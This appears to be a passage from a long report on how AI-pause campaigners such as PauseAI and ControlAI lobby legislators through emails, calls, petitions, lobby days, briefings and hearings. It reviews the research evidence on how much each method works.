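The dispute matters little in practice to most volunteers. Someone in Leeds has a British MP but no representative in Congress, so she can press Parliament or no legislature at all. It matters much more to donors and paid staff, who can choose where to work. British politicians seem fairly easy to reach, judging by the 125 signatures that three ControlAI advisors collected. The value of reaching them depends on how the US and China would react, which nobody has been able to measure.

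### Whether partisan allies help or harm

PauseAI chooses language and partners that it hopes will appeal across the mainstream political spectrum. Da Rui and Fournes think a movement needs this breadth to grow quickly, and they list polarization among the ways it could fail. Some pause advocates have worried since 2023 that if Trump announced he wanted to pause AI, his opponents might suddenly turn against the idea.

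Garrison thinks it is a mistake to avoid partisans for fear of polarizing an issue. A politician who takes up a popular issue looks better without making the issue look worse. Trump backed down on tariffs and on what Garrison calls the Minneapolis occupation, both times under intense partisan criticism. When Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, many right-wing users agreed with him while insisting that they disliked him. A movement that avoids partisans also gives up many of the largest audiences.

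These are a few examples picked to make a point, and the tariff case is weaker than it looks. The tariffs alarmed investors and Trump's retreat relieved them, so investors and his critics wanted the same thing. A pause on AI, by contrast, would probably frighten investors. Garrison acknowledges that it would be exceedingly hard to get Trump to do something he thought was bad for the stock market.

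Campaigners in Washington also have reason to keep some Republicans on board. Hashim expected a strong AI bill to pass in early 2027, but even with 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republican votes and then Trump's signature. Irwin and colleagues expect the Democrats to divide over AI policy because so many different types of Democrats won, so campaigners cannot count on the whole party's votes.

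Party positions on AI are still fairly loose. Sanders attended an AI conference in September alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Hashim and colleagues note that Moran, the Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act, has argued that his party should respond to voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. This falls far short of a pause, but a Republican can argue for it without breaking with his party.

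The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Garrison wants support for both right-wing and left-wing groups worried about AI, and PauseAI's rule applies to its own name and message. A movement could have outspoken allies in both parties while the group that sends constituents to meet lawmakers stays neutral. A volunteer will have a harder time persuading a Republican congressman if her group is known for campaigning against him.

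## Emails, phone calls and petitions to lawmakers

Writing to a lawmaker takes a few minutes and needs no training, so it is an obvious first task for a new volunteer. Wiblin lists it as one of seven ways ordinary people can help, and says representatives take personal, effortful contact very seriously. Most of the people who open the messages are junior staffers and interns, and a message's effect depends first on what they do with it.

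### What happens to a message

Congressional offices can handle mail however they like. Abernathy's *Managing constituent correspondence* describes a survey of 107 House offices from 2013 and 2014, in which one representative said that "there are 435 different ways it's done." Most messages still go through roughly the same steps.

Staffers first check that the sender lives in the district or state, because only residents can vote for or against the lawmaker. Many state legislative offices throw away messages from anyone else, according to Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*.

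The message then goes into a database. Software logs emails automatically, but staff have to enter phone calls by hand. In Abernathy's survey, 95% of offices recorded every letter and email, 79% recorded phone calls, and only 9% recorded Facebook messages.

Abernathy found that 89% of offices then tagged messages by issue, but only 65% noted which side the writer took. The other offices could record both a plea to pause AI and a plea to leave the industry alone simply as "AI".

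Staffers also group messages with identical wording. A form message is a prepared text that many people send with little or no change, so a staffer can read one copy, add the others to the tally and send everyone the same reply. A staffer has to read each personalized message, in which a constituent gives their own reasons, to find out what it is about. If it is striking enough, the staffer may show it to a colleague or copy a passage into the office's mail report.

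People often can't tell from a lawmaker's reply whether their message had any effect. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that helps offices run better, advises them in its *Summary of Constituent Correspondence Tactics* to limit the most detailed replies to 30% of those they send. Less important mail gets a more generic answer. This includes mail about bills that never reach the floor, which so far would cover a bill to pause AI. Roll Call (2008) reported on a survey in which 91% of people who had contacted Congress wanted a reply and about two-thirds got one. Almost half of those who got a reply thought it was too partisan or didn't answer their question.

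Most offices circulate a regular mail report. In Abernathy's study, about a third of offices listed every issue in the report, 49% listed only the issues that drew the most messages, and 17% listed none. Only nine offices said they separated messages for and against. A form email therefore does well if it helps put AI on a short list of busy topics. A lawmaker who reads that list learns that people care about AI, but usually not what they want done.

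Samantha McDonald surveyed staffers in 26 congressional offices and concluded that mail from constituents rarely influences policy. Offices use it to monitor sentiment and to send replies, she writes in LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*. Junior staffers told her that most messages were misinformed, badly timed or unrelated to the lawmaker's current work. The Congressional Management Foundation replied, in *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress*, that she had surveyed only junior staff, so her findings don't cover the senior advisers who help lawmakers decide. That objection is fair, but senior advisers mostly see what junior staffers choose to pass on.

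### What staffers say about form and personalized messages

The Congressional Management Foundation has asked congressional staffers several times how much influence different kinds of contact might have on an undecided lawmaker. The table combines two of these surveys. The 2010 figures come from *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011), for which 194 senior managers and mail staffers answered the question. The 2015 figures come from *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017), for which about 190 staffers answered.

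| Contact with the Washington office | "A lot" of influence, 2010 | "Some" or "a lot", 2010 | "Some" or "a lot", 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized email | 19% | 88% | 92% |
| Personalized letter | 20% | 90% | 88% |
| Phone call | 14% | 86% | 84% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 82% | 83% |
| Form email | 1% | 51% | 56% |

These are staffers' opinions, and no one checked them against what the lawmakers did. The sponsors of the two reports included a society for association executives, whose members run campaigns of this kind. The gap between personalized and form messages is probably more reliable than the percentages, because staffers' wish to look responsive should inflate the figures for both kinds of message.

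The table shows little decline in the influence of form letters and a larger one for personalized letters, although the foundation says that form campaigns are becoming less effective. *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, the foundation's report on a 2004 survey, found that 44% of staffers thought a personalized letter would have a lot of influence, compared with 3% for a form letter. By 2010, the figure for personalized letters had fallen to 20%. Different people answered each time, so some of the fall may be due to chance, but even a carefully written letter seems to have less influence as the volume of mail grows.

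Many staffers also doubt that form messages are genuine. In 2004, half believed that such messages were sent in people's names without their knowledge or consent. Fitch and colleagues report that in 2015, 47% still believed this about most form campaigns.

Volunteers can make their messages stand out by explaining how a bill would affect the district or state, or by telling a personal story. In 2015, 91% of staffers found it helpful when a message explained local effects, but only 9% said that messages frequently did so. For personal stories, the figures were 79% and 18%. Local effects are hard to describe for volunteers whose main worry is extinction, which would affect every district alike. They may do better to describe what they have seen AI do at their own job or their children's school, and then explain why they fear worse.

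Researchers have also tested wording in a hypothetical experiment. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 senior staffers from 91 offices in August 2016. They asked each staffer to imagine that the office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied the number of letters and how similar their wording was. When the letters were similarly worded, staffers were less likely to mention them to the lawmaker, by about half a point on a four-point scale, and gave them less weight in their advice. Staffers did not consider these letters any less representative of the district, so they seem to have discounted them for showing little effort.

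### Experiments with real legislators

Daniel Bergan, of Michigan State University, has run two experiments that measured votes instead of opinions. In the first, only some New Hampshire legislators received emails in favor of a bill. An average of about three emails raised support by 20 percentage points, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post that reviews the evidence on messaging campaigns. Bergan called the effect substantial in a conclusion that the blog Better Democracy NZ (2009) reprinted.

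The small size of the districts makes such a large effect from three emails easier to believe. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and probably gets little mail. The emails were probably form messages, though the study didn't specify. If so, even form messages can work on legislators who get little mail.

The second experiment took place in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Rick Cole randomly assigned legislators to receive no calls or about 22, 33 or 65 calls (Bergan 2015). A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. If they agreed, the firm connected them on the spot. Legislators assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

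Extra calls made no detectable difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough. But the trial split only 148 Michigan legislators into four groups, so it could have missed a real difference between 22 calls and 65. The estimated effect of 11 to 12 points may also be exaggerated because the trial was so small. Bergan warns that the bill was not very prominent and that the parties had no clear positions on it, and he expects calls to matter less on well-known or divisive issues.

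None of the four experiments that Camp and colleagues ran with lobbyists moved legislators, but they tested a quite different tactic. The lobbyists supplied research about bills, such as a one-page report on grants to colleges. In two of the experiments, legislators in the comparison group also got an email asking for their support, without the research, so those two could show whether the research helped but not whether asking did.

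The most likely explanation for the difference is that legislators learn about a policy from a lobbyist's report but about a voter from a constituent's call. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan (2020) that supports this. It found some evidence that constituents' calls made state legislators more likely to support an interest group's bill, while a call from the group's staffer did not. Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state senator, likewise found that contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial effect on legislation and that campaign contributions seemed to have no significant effect. Comparisons like Smith's can overstate constituents' influence, though, because people write most when an issue is already gaining momentum.

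The studies also measured different outcomes. Bergan counted votes that legislators had to cast. Three of the lobbying experiments used supportive tweets as the outcome, but hardly any legislators posted them, whether lobbied or not. The fourth used co-sponsorship, and a disabled veteran briefed almost all of his assigned legislators in person, to no effect. AI campaigners have mostly been asking for co-sponsors, so this result should worry them more than the tweet results.

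Camp and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. Lobbyists, party leaders, journalists and constituents all try to influence the same legislator, who has to ignore most of them most of the time, so they can't all have large, independent effects.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments in Congress, or with messages about AI. Both bills Bergan studied had reached a vote, which no bill to ban superintelligence has done.

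### Whether offices already know what voters think

Lawmakers often don't know their constituents' views, so messages from constituents can tell them something new. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared 3,765 state politicians' guesses about their constituents' opinions on nine issues with the constituents' actual opinions. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies.

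Congressional staffers make similar mistakes. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked senior staffers about five issues, including gun control and the minimum wage, and found that they misjudged public opinion in their district or state on all of them. Staffers who disagreed with their constituents guessed less accurately, as did those who had more contact with business and conservative groups than with mass-membership groups. Staffers also thought that letters from businesses represented the district better than letters from ordinary constituents. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, though those who did resembled senior staffers generally in most respects.

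Later research has confirmed only part of this. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Alex Furnas discussed work that found unelected political elites also assume the public shares their views. The work gave less support to the idea of a general conservative slant.

No one seems to have run the same test on AI. If staffers hear about AI mainly from companies, they may well underestimate how many voters want it slowed down. The staffer in Australia who said no constituent had ever raised AI was probably not unusual.

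Sending lawmakers poll results may not correct their misjudgments of public opinion. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered legislators accurate data on opinion in their own districts. Few looked at the data, and those who did judged their constituents' views no more accurately afterwards. A letter may have more effect because its author might base their vote on the issue, and a poll doesn't show who would.

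### How far 195,000 messages go

ControlAI's total of over 195,000 messages to American officials is the largest published count for AI risk. If all of them went to Congress, the 535 offices received an average of about 364 each, or about seven a week over the roughly one year the campaign had been running.

*Writing Your Representatives* reports that a typical congressional office received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and may now receive about 3,000, though it found no good source for the newer figure. Seven messages in a week would be less than 1% of the 2013 total and about 0.2% of the newer one.

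This average hides a large difference between the two chambers, because every voter in the 50 states has one representative and two senators. Suppose that 65,000 people each wrote once to all three. A House office would have received about 150 messages in a year, or three a week, and a Senate office about 1,300, or 25 a week. If the 150 messages to a House office all arrived in the same week, they might put AI on its list of top issues, but at three a week they probably wouldn't. ControlAI doesn't seem to have published a breakdown by office or date, so its total could fit either case.

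It is also unclear how many people replaced the tool's prepared text with their own message. *Writing Your Representatives* noted that the prepared text expressed general concern about extinction instead of naming a bill. By mid-2026, ControlAI was describing the messages as requests for legislation to prohibit superintelligence. That request is clearer, but Senator Sanders didn't unveil such a bill until September. Many offices log mail as for or against a numbered bill, so the same message would probably be easier to count now.

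*Writing Your Representatives* also estimates how many messages it takes to change the result of one vote. Its model takes the effects from Bergan's two experiments, reduces them to be cautious, and scales them up by population. The estimate is about 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a plausible range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. On the central estimate, 195,000 messages would have had about a 9% chance of changing one result. If the model is right, that is a respectable result for a few minutes of each person's time. But the model is based on two state bills, assumes that people write their own letters, and applies only when there is a vote to change. ControlAI's messages are more likely to have helped earlier, for instance by making an office more willing to accept a briefing.

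### Whether five to ten letters can shift an office

Activists sometimes claim that far fewer messages are needed. In *Explaining the Joke*, a PauseAI volunteer writes that a few personalized letters can significantly change a politician's stance on an emerging issue, and that five to ten might be enough. The claim is based on personal interviews.

Other evidence gives some support to the idea that a modest number of letters can matter. The American Astronomical Society tells its members in *So how often do I have to write?* that about five letters in a week make an issue important in a congressional office, though a senator's office takes slightly more. The staffers who imagined receiving letters about a bill were much more likely to mention 20 letters to the lawmaker than two, and gave them more weight. They did not clearly give 200 letters more weight than 20.

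But getting lawmakers to notice an issue is easier than changing their position on it. The astronomers' advice also says that many hundreds of letters have persuaded members of Congress to act. Bergan's experiments did change votes with a few messages, but in much smaller districts. Three emails to a New Hampshire legislator amount to one for every 1,000 constituents, which would mean 760 emails in a congressional district of about 760,000 people. A Michigan state representative has about 90,000 constituents, so the 22 calls there would become roughly 190. These estimates are crude because attention needn't scale with population, but both are far above ten.

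Five to ten good letters in one week could plausibly get AI discussed in an office that receives little mail, and might win over a state legislator who had never thought about the issue. They usually won't persuade an undecided member of Congress to support a pause. They may still help if the writers then ask for a meeting, since the office will already have a record of their concern.

### What petitions and open letters add

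A petition seldom puts much pressure on an individual lawmaker. The Resistbot petition for Sanders's bill had 645 signers. If it sent a letter from each of them to both of their senators, the average Senate office received about 13 copies of the same text. For about $10, Resistbot will also text the petition to an estimated 160 people. This is a cheap way to find supporters, but an office that discounts low-effort messages has good reason to give the resulting letters little weight.

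The UK government responds to petitions on Parliament's website that reach 10,000 signatures, and at 100,000 a committee considers them for debate. The US Congress has no such thresholds. The UK government's response may be dismissive, but it puts the government's position on record, and campaigners can hold ministers to it later.

A single person can sometimes get a similar result. The German website Abgeordnetenwatch lets anyone put a public question to a member of the Bundestag or the European Parliament, and publishes any reply. *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a contact page for people in Germany, recommends the site as a more personal alternative to ControlAI's prepared message and supplies a short question for people in a hurry. Politicians can ignore a question on the site, but they can't delete it as they could an email.

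For the organizers, the list of signers may be worth more than the petition. People who leave an email address have shown some interest, and the group can invite them to a local meeting or ask them to call when a bill comes up. A group that never contacts its signers again throws away most of what it gained. (Lawmakers' offices keep these addresses too, and use them to send replies.)

Open letters depend more on who signs them than on how many people do. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its signers include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In Germany, about 150 professors have signed a declaration on the dangers of AI. The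 names can reassure a lawmaker's staff that the concern isn't a fringe one, and they give the lawmaker somebody to point to if a journalist asks why he is talking about extinction. Neither letter has enough signers to impress a staffer who is counting votes. Nobody seems to have measured whether either letter changed a lawmaker's position.

### Messages that AI writes

AI can easily produce a thousand letters that all differ, which makes it harder for lawmakers' offices to spot a form campaign. In a 2020 test, when the technology was far weaker, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed more than 7,000 state legislators, using some messages written by students and some by the language model GPT-3. Legislators replied to the AI's messages only about two percentage points less often than to the students'.

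AI may, for a while, give form messages the weight of personalized ones. But offices value a personalized message as a sign that somebody cared enough to write it, and they will stop treating it as one if they come to assume that software did the work. Staffers have long been suspicious of form messages, which suggests they would react this way. Phone calls and visits would then probably count for more, because they still take some of the constituent's time. An AI safety group would have more to lose than most groups if a lawmaker's office discovered that a machine had written its supporters' letters.

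## Lobby days and meetings with lawmakers

Constituents can also ask to meet with their lawmakers' offices. In the Congressional Management Foundation's 2010 survey, 46% of congressional staffers said a visit from constituents would have a lot of influence on an undecided lawmaker, while about 20% said the same of a personalized letter. On a lobby day, many supporters meet with their own lawmakers' offices, so dozens of offices receive the same request within a day or two.

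### From the request to the follow-up

PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* is for people who have never lobbied before. It tells them to request a meeting through the lawmaker's website, call if two weeks pass without an answer, and expect to wait four to six weeks for the date. It recommends meeting with the Washington office, even by video, over meeting with a local office in person, because local offices mostly help residents with their individual problems.

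According to the guide, anyone persistent enough will get a meeting, but it may not be with anyone senior. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get more access to senior people. A liberal group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local supporters, all of whom were campaign donors, but told only a randomly chosen subset of the offices that they were donors. Those offices made senior policymakers available three to four times as often as the others, so a volunteer who is only a constituent will probably meet with a staffer.

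PauseAI UK (2026) invited supporters to Parliament on June 23, 2026, to ask their MPs for a law making AI companies liable for severe harm. Anyone without an appointment could fill out a "green card," which goes to the MP in the chamber and requests an immediate meeting. The event page showed twelve people registered.

Meetings with lawmakers in the US usually last 15 to 30 minutes. PauseAI's sample agenda for a 30-minute meeting sets aside five minutes for introductions, ten for the problem, five for the request and ten for questions about the lawmaker's own views. The discussion of the problem includes a personal reason for concern, such as a parent's fear for their child's future.

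Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British lawmakers, opens meetings with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company chiefs called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and hands over the list of signers. She explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she lacks the authority to make such a claim herself. Volunteers have borrowed this opening from professionals like her. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* that Alon Torres made for meetings in Congress allots five minutes to who is worried and leaves the request for the last eight. Following that schedule in a 15-minute meeting would be a mistake, and a constituent who talks mainly about Nobel laureates neglects the one thing a professional can't offer, a local vote.

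Volunteers should ask for something the lawmaker can do, such as co-sponsoring a specific bill. One British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through to ask what they could do about the problem, and she now brings up next steps earlier. An American staffer will typically say that they can't speak for the lawmaker but will get back to the visitor. The guide therefore advises volunteers to send a thank-you email straight away that repeats the request, write again after two weeks, and seek another meeting after four weeks or more. Volunteers can also leave a two-page summary. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) provides a four-page one.

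A staffer may know more about technology policy than the lawmaker she works for, and her advice often helps decide whether the lawmaker signs on to a bill. She may also be wrong about what voters think, as senior staffers were on every issue in the survey by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues. If the visitors don't convince her, she can choose not to mention them to the lawmaker, though the follow-up email at least gives her something to forward.

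### Answering the China objection

Many offices will ask why America should stop while China carries on. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, says a staffer asked his visitors whether they were the idiots who wanted China to win. Leahy replied that pausing alone would obviously be dumb, and that the two countries should negotiate as the superpowers did in the Cold War. By his account, the staffer was taken aback.

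PauseAI US also suggests that its volunteers mention that China has publicly said it doesn't want to lose control of AI either, and that inspectors could check compliance with an agreement because so few suppliers make the necessary chips. These points answer the charge that campaigners want America to disarm by itself well, but they don't show that China would sign an agreement or keep to it. A volunteer who claims they do may lose the trust of a well-informed staffer.

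The cheat sheet contains the same kind of mistake in its answer to another objection, that "experts disagree." According to the cheat sheet, they disagree only about how large the risk is, and none put it below 10%. Many AI researchers give much lower figures. García Martínez gives safer advice. She recommends admitting uncertainty, because lawmakers constantly meet people who sound sure of themselves.

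### The Washington lobby day of April 2026

PauseAI US held its lobby day as part of PauseCon, a conference in Washington from April 11 to 14. The group advertised the conference as training in grassroots lobbying, followed by meetings between participants and the offices of their own representative and senators. Workshops were on Sunday and the meetings were on Monday and Tuesday, with a rally outside the Capitol on Monday afternoon. Volunteers came from as far away as Idaho and Alaska.

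Felix De Simone, the group's organizing director, arranged meetings for at least sixty people. Each had three offices to visit, which could have meant 180 appointments, but people from the same state visited their senators together, and some offices had no time free. Volunteers dropped in on the fully booked offices anyway to leave material and get a contact for later.

Participants were trained to ask first for support for a global treaty to halt frontier AI development and for a public statement about the risk of extinction. The fallback request was support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill that would require federal testing of advanced AI systems. Members of certain committees got an extra request, such as to hold a hearing on extinction risk or push for a vote on the bill.

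The fallback was probably the more useful request for most offices. A House member can speak in favor of a treaty but can't negotiate or ratify one, while any senator could have co-sponsored the bill that afternoon. But the volunteers had heard some people describe the bill as solid regulation and others describe it as meant mainly to send a message.

One participant, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that also wants to stop superintelligence, gave a detailed account of the two days. The participant met staff from four offices, but nobody was free at a fifth, Senator Cory Booker's. All five lawmakers were Democrats, and Republicans controlled the committees, so the extra requests were of little use.

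The participant liked working in pairs, with one person explaining the technology and the other the policy. In one meeting, an engineer covered AI and the participant covered policy. In the participant's favorite meeting, with the office of Representative Veronica Escobar of El Paso, the participant covered AI and De Simone covered policy. Escobar had to vote and could only say hello. The constituent who had requested the meeting couldn't come, so Escobar's staff heard only from two practiced advocates. This may well have improved the conversation, but Yan's experiment with phone calls suggests that the constituent's absence mattered.

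The participant thought the meetings had made progress but found it hard to say how much, since staffers are paid to be friendly and make visitors feel heard. García Martínez finds politicians hard to read for the same reason, so he looks for actions that require some effort or put their reputation at stake, such as a public endorsement or an introduction to a colleague. The participant's account includes one modest success by that standard, in which some New Jersey volunteers left a meeting with a possible lead on at least two more offices.

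The rally drew little outside attention in a city that has many rallies. The participant valued it because it made the volunteers feel part of something, which could help if it keeps them writing to the same staffers through the summer. One local organizer told the conference that he had followed up with his representative's office for weeks before it gave its support.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain and the United States

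ControlAI mostly sends paid staff to brief lawmakers. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Lawmakers themselves attended 126 of them, or 90%. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that in the United States, the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices in roughly nine months.

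Lobbying is easier in Britain partly because its politicians have so few staff. García Martínez found that MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituency work, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. About a third of her meetings were with Lords. Because they never face an election, letter-writing campaigns put no electoral pressure on them, though they can still be persuaded in a briefing.

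Early on, she got one signature for every three lawmakers briefed. By May 2026, ControlAI put the rate at 48.5%. That rate excludes lawmakers who signed by email or before their meeting began, so it is lower than the 78% found by dividing all 125 signers by about 160 meetings. Even if all 160 meetings counted, a 48.5% rate would yield about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, must have come some other way.

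Those 47 signatures suggest that a fair number of lawmakers didn't need a briefing to sign. If a quarter of the 78 would also have signed after just an email, the briefings added about 58 signatures.

Selection could also greatly inflate the signing rate, because the lawmakers most interested in the issue are the ones who accept meetings. Suppose ControlAI had invited 1,000 lawmakers, of whom 160 came and 78 signed. If the 840 who stayed away would have been half as likely to sign after a briefing, briefing everyone would have produced about 280 signatures, a rate of 28%. If only a tenth of the 840 would have signed, the rate would have been 16%.

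The rise in the share of lawmakers who signed, from one in three to almost one in two, may be partly due to selection. If a third of the first 70 signed and nearly half of all 160 did, then around 60% of the later ones must have signed (somewhat fewer if some of the first 70 signed later). García Martínez had gained practice by then, but she also writes that once she had 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing their colleagues, and people tend to introduce colleagues they expect to be interested. Lawmakers may also find it safer to sign a list that already has fifty names on it.

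ControlAI could measure how many more lawmakers sign the statement after a briefing than after an email. Among lawmakers who have accepted a meeting, it could brief a random half right away and email the statement to the rest. A few weeks later, it would compare how many in each group had signed, and then brief the emailed group. If 25% signed after the email and 48.5% after a briefing, about 125 lawmakers in total would be enough to detect the difference, fewer than ControlAI has already briefed in Britain.

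The lawmakers signed a statement that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but the only request in it is for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. That is much easier to sign than a call for a ban. García Martínez says the conversations moved on to prohibition once lawmakers understood the issue better.

Some of the signatories also took action in Parliament. On January 29, 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate by asking what the government planned to do about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, a group of MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. In an article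 for PoliticsHome, the MP who proposed it later urged the House of Lords to take it up in the autumn. By July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, was describing Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords, as leading the effort through ControlAI.

ControlAI's evaluators compared its recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which uses pressure from constituents to promote a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 supporters in Parliament a year. ControlAI gained about 94, although a quarter of its signers sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask was slower but achieved much more. It got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. It also had over a hundred staff and a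 public that already accepted the problem, so the comparison hardly proves that letters work better than briefings. It does suggest that signatures gathered quickly from backbenchers may not be enough. Ministers, who control most legislation, held about one meeting with ControlAI and at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its allies over roughly the same period.

### What volunteers have managed in parliaments

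PauseAI Germany says it has briefed more than forty members of the Bundestag. Its entry in the lobbying register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 101 members and seven people who lobby for it, with no paid lobbyists or lobbying expenses in 2025. Volunteers can evidently get meetings without spending money on lobbying. The group doesn't seem to have published what the lawmakers it briefed did afterwards, so no one can calculate a rate like ControlAI's.

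In Australia, PauseAI credits its emails and a volunteer's question at a town hall with prompting five politicians to sign the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. Politicians may find it harder to put off a request in front of an audience than in a private meeting, though those who dislike being cornered could become less willing to agree.

PauseAI UK's best-documented result is a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber, on December 10, 2025. The group proposed the debate, sent a memo to all MPs and drafted parts of some speeches. Its director believes three MPs used its notes. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed, who opened the debate, thanked two PauseAI organizers by name and urged colleagues to read the group's briefing, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

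This is unusually clear evidence that volunteers affected what politicians said, because the politician said so on the record. It is weaker evidence that they affected policy. Westminster Hall debates can't end in a vote on the topic. Mohamed warned of extinction but asked for an AI bill and perhaps a dedicated committee, which is far less than a pause. Other MPs spoke about sign-language translation and bias against women on LinkedIn. The chair of the science and technology committee reported that the minister responsible had promised legislation where it was needed but had not committed to an AI bill.

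The debate did lead to a working relationship between Mohamed and PauseAI UK. He later proposed one of the group's amendments to the cybersecurity bill and asked the group for input on questions to ministers. He is an independent, however, so he can't bring a party's votes with him.

A film screening two months earlier shows that an event in Parliament can draw few politicians. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* told supporters that volunteers and MPs had watched a film about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. When a commenter asked for numbers, the organizer recalled two MPs, one lord and four or five staffers. That might still have been a decent evening for a group trying to make its case to a few interested people, but three separate appointments would have reached the same politicians and left more time to talk with each.

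### Experiments on meetings and briefings

Some trials of briefings have had more encouraging results than the four by Camp and colleagues, and they offer clues about who should give briefings and where.

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer had staff in a state legislature brief randomly chosen members about bills, and the briefed members were more likely to co-sponsor them. Legislators may trust a colleague's staff more than an outside advocate. His later study, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), found that legislators also take cues from one another. These results make it more plausible that lawmakers who support ControlAI could win over colleagues whom its staff could not.

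The setting may matter as well. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues worked with a professional lobbyist and randomly assigned state legislators' offices to be lobbied in a social setting, lobbied in a conventional office meeting, or not contacted. Lobbying in the social setting won more support for the policy. Few volunteers can take a legislator to dinner, and ethics rules may limit what they can pay for. Accepting a coffee from a legislator is a cheaper way to make a meeting more social. García Martínez was once horrified when a colleague let an MP stand in a long queue to buy him one, until the colleague explained that visitors who rush through their talking points seem to be selling something.

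In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 New Mexico voters about a proposed tax rebate and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their districts shortly before a vote. Those legislators voted much more in line with local opinion than the rest. This seems to contradict Kalla and Porter, who found that few legislators looked at such data. The most likely reason for the difference is that the New Mexico results concerned a single decision that the legislators were about to make.

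A volunteer could apply this by bringing evidence of local opinion to a meeting shortly before a vote or a deadline for co-sponsors. A representative learns less about her own district from national polls, which ControlAI and Torres both use. The method can backfire if local opinion is unfavorable, because legislators in the experiment followed it in either direction.

### The politician who agreed but wanted more public support

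PauseAI presented its case to the European Parliament on February 23, 2026, at a conference hosted by the Czech member Ondřej Kolář. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gave the main speech, and eight of the Parliament's 720 members came. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with the group there but asked for more public support. According to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, she also said that momentum was building toward a moratorium and suggested working with AI companies' chief executives on a framework. She may have been less committed to a pause than "agreed" implies.

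About 100 people demonstrated outside afterwards. The conference followed a training weekend for about 80 activists from 15 countries, so many of the demonstrators were probably visitors who couldn't vote for Bricmont. Participants founded a Belgian chapter within weeks, which was sensible because Bricmont now has organized constituents who can lobby her.

It is less clear how much the volunteers can offer her. Members of the European Parliament win their seats through party lists, so Bricmont's place on her party's list may matter more to her career than several hundred letters. Belgian volunteers might do better to approach her party as well, and to ask her how much support she would consider enough and what she would do once she had it. If she named a number and an action, such as proposing an amendment, the chapter would have a target and could later check whether she did what she had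 agreed to do.

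## Testimony at hearings and public comments on rules

Unlike private meetings with a lawmaker's office, testimony and written comments usually go on a public record, so anyone can later compare what campaigners asked for with the final text. Legislators don't have to act on testimony, but a US agency that wants to issue a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, take comments and answer the significant ones. A court can throw out the rule if the agency skips these steps.

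### Who gets to speak at a hearing

Committee leaders choose the witnesses who speak at length. In Congress nobody else speaks, though others can ask to add a written statement to the record. In California's legislature, after a few main witnesses on each side have spoken for a few minutes, anyone else in the room can come to the microphone to give a name, an affiliation and a position. This takes a few seconds and leaves no time for an argument. An organization that sends a letter about a week before the hearing can also get its name into the staff's written analysis of the bill.

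City councils often give each resident up to three minutes to speak. *Mode 7*, a playbook for volunteers, has a script of about 110 words, which takes less than a minute to read. In it, the resident asks only that someone on the council's staff spend 20 minutes learning about AI oversight. A council can grant that request, unlike a request for a treaty. But it is also easy to agree to and forget, so a resident might do better to ask the council to publish a list of the AI systems it uses.

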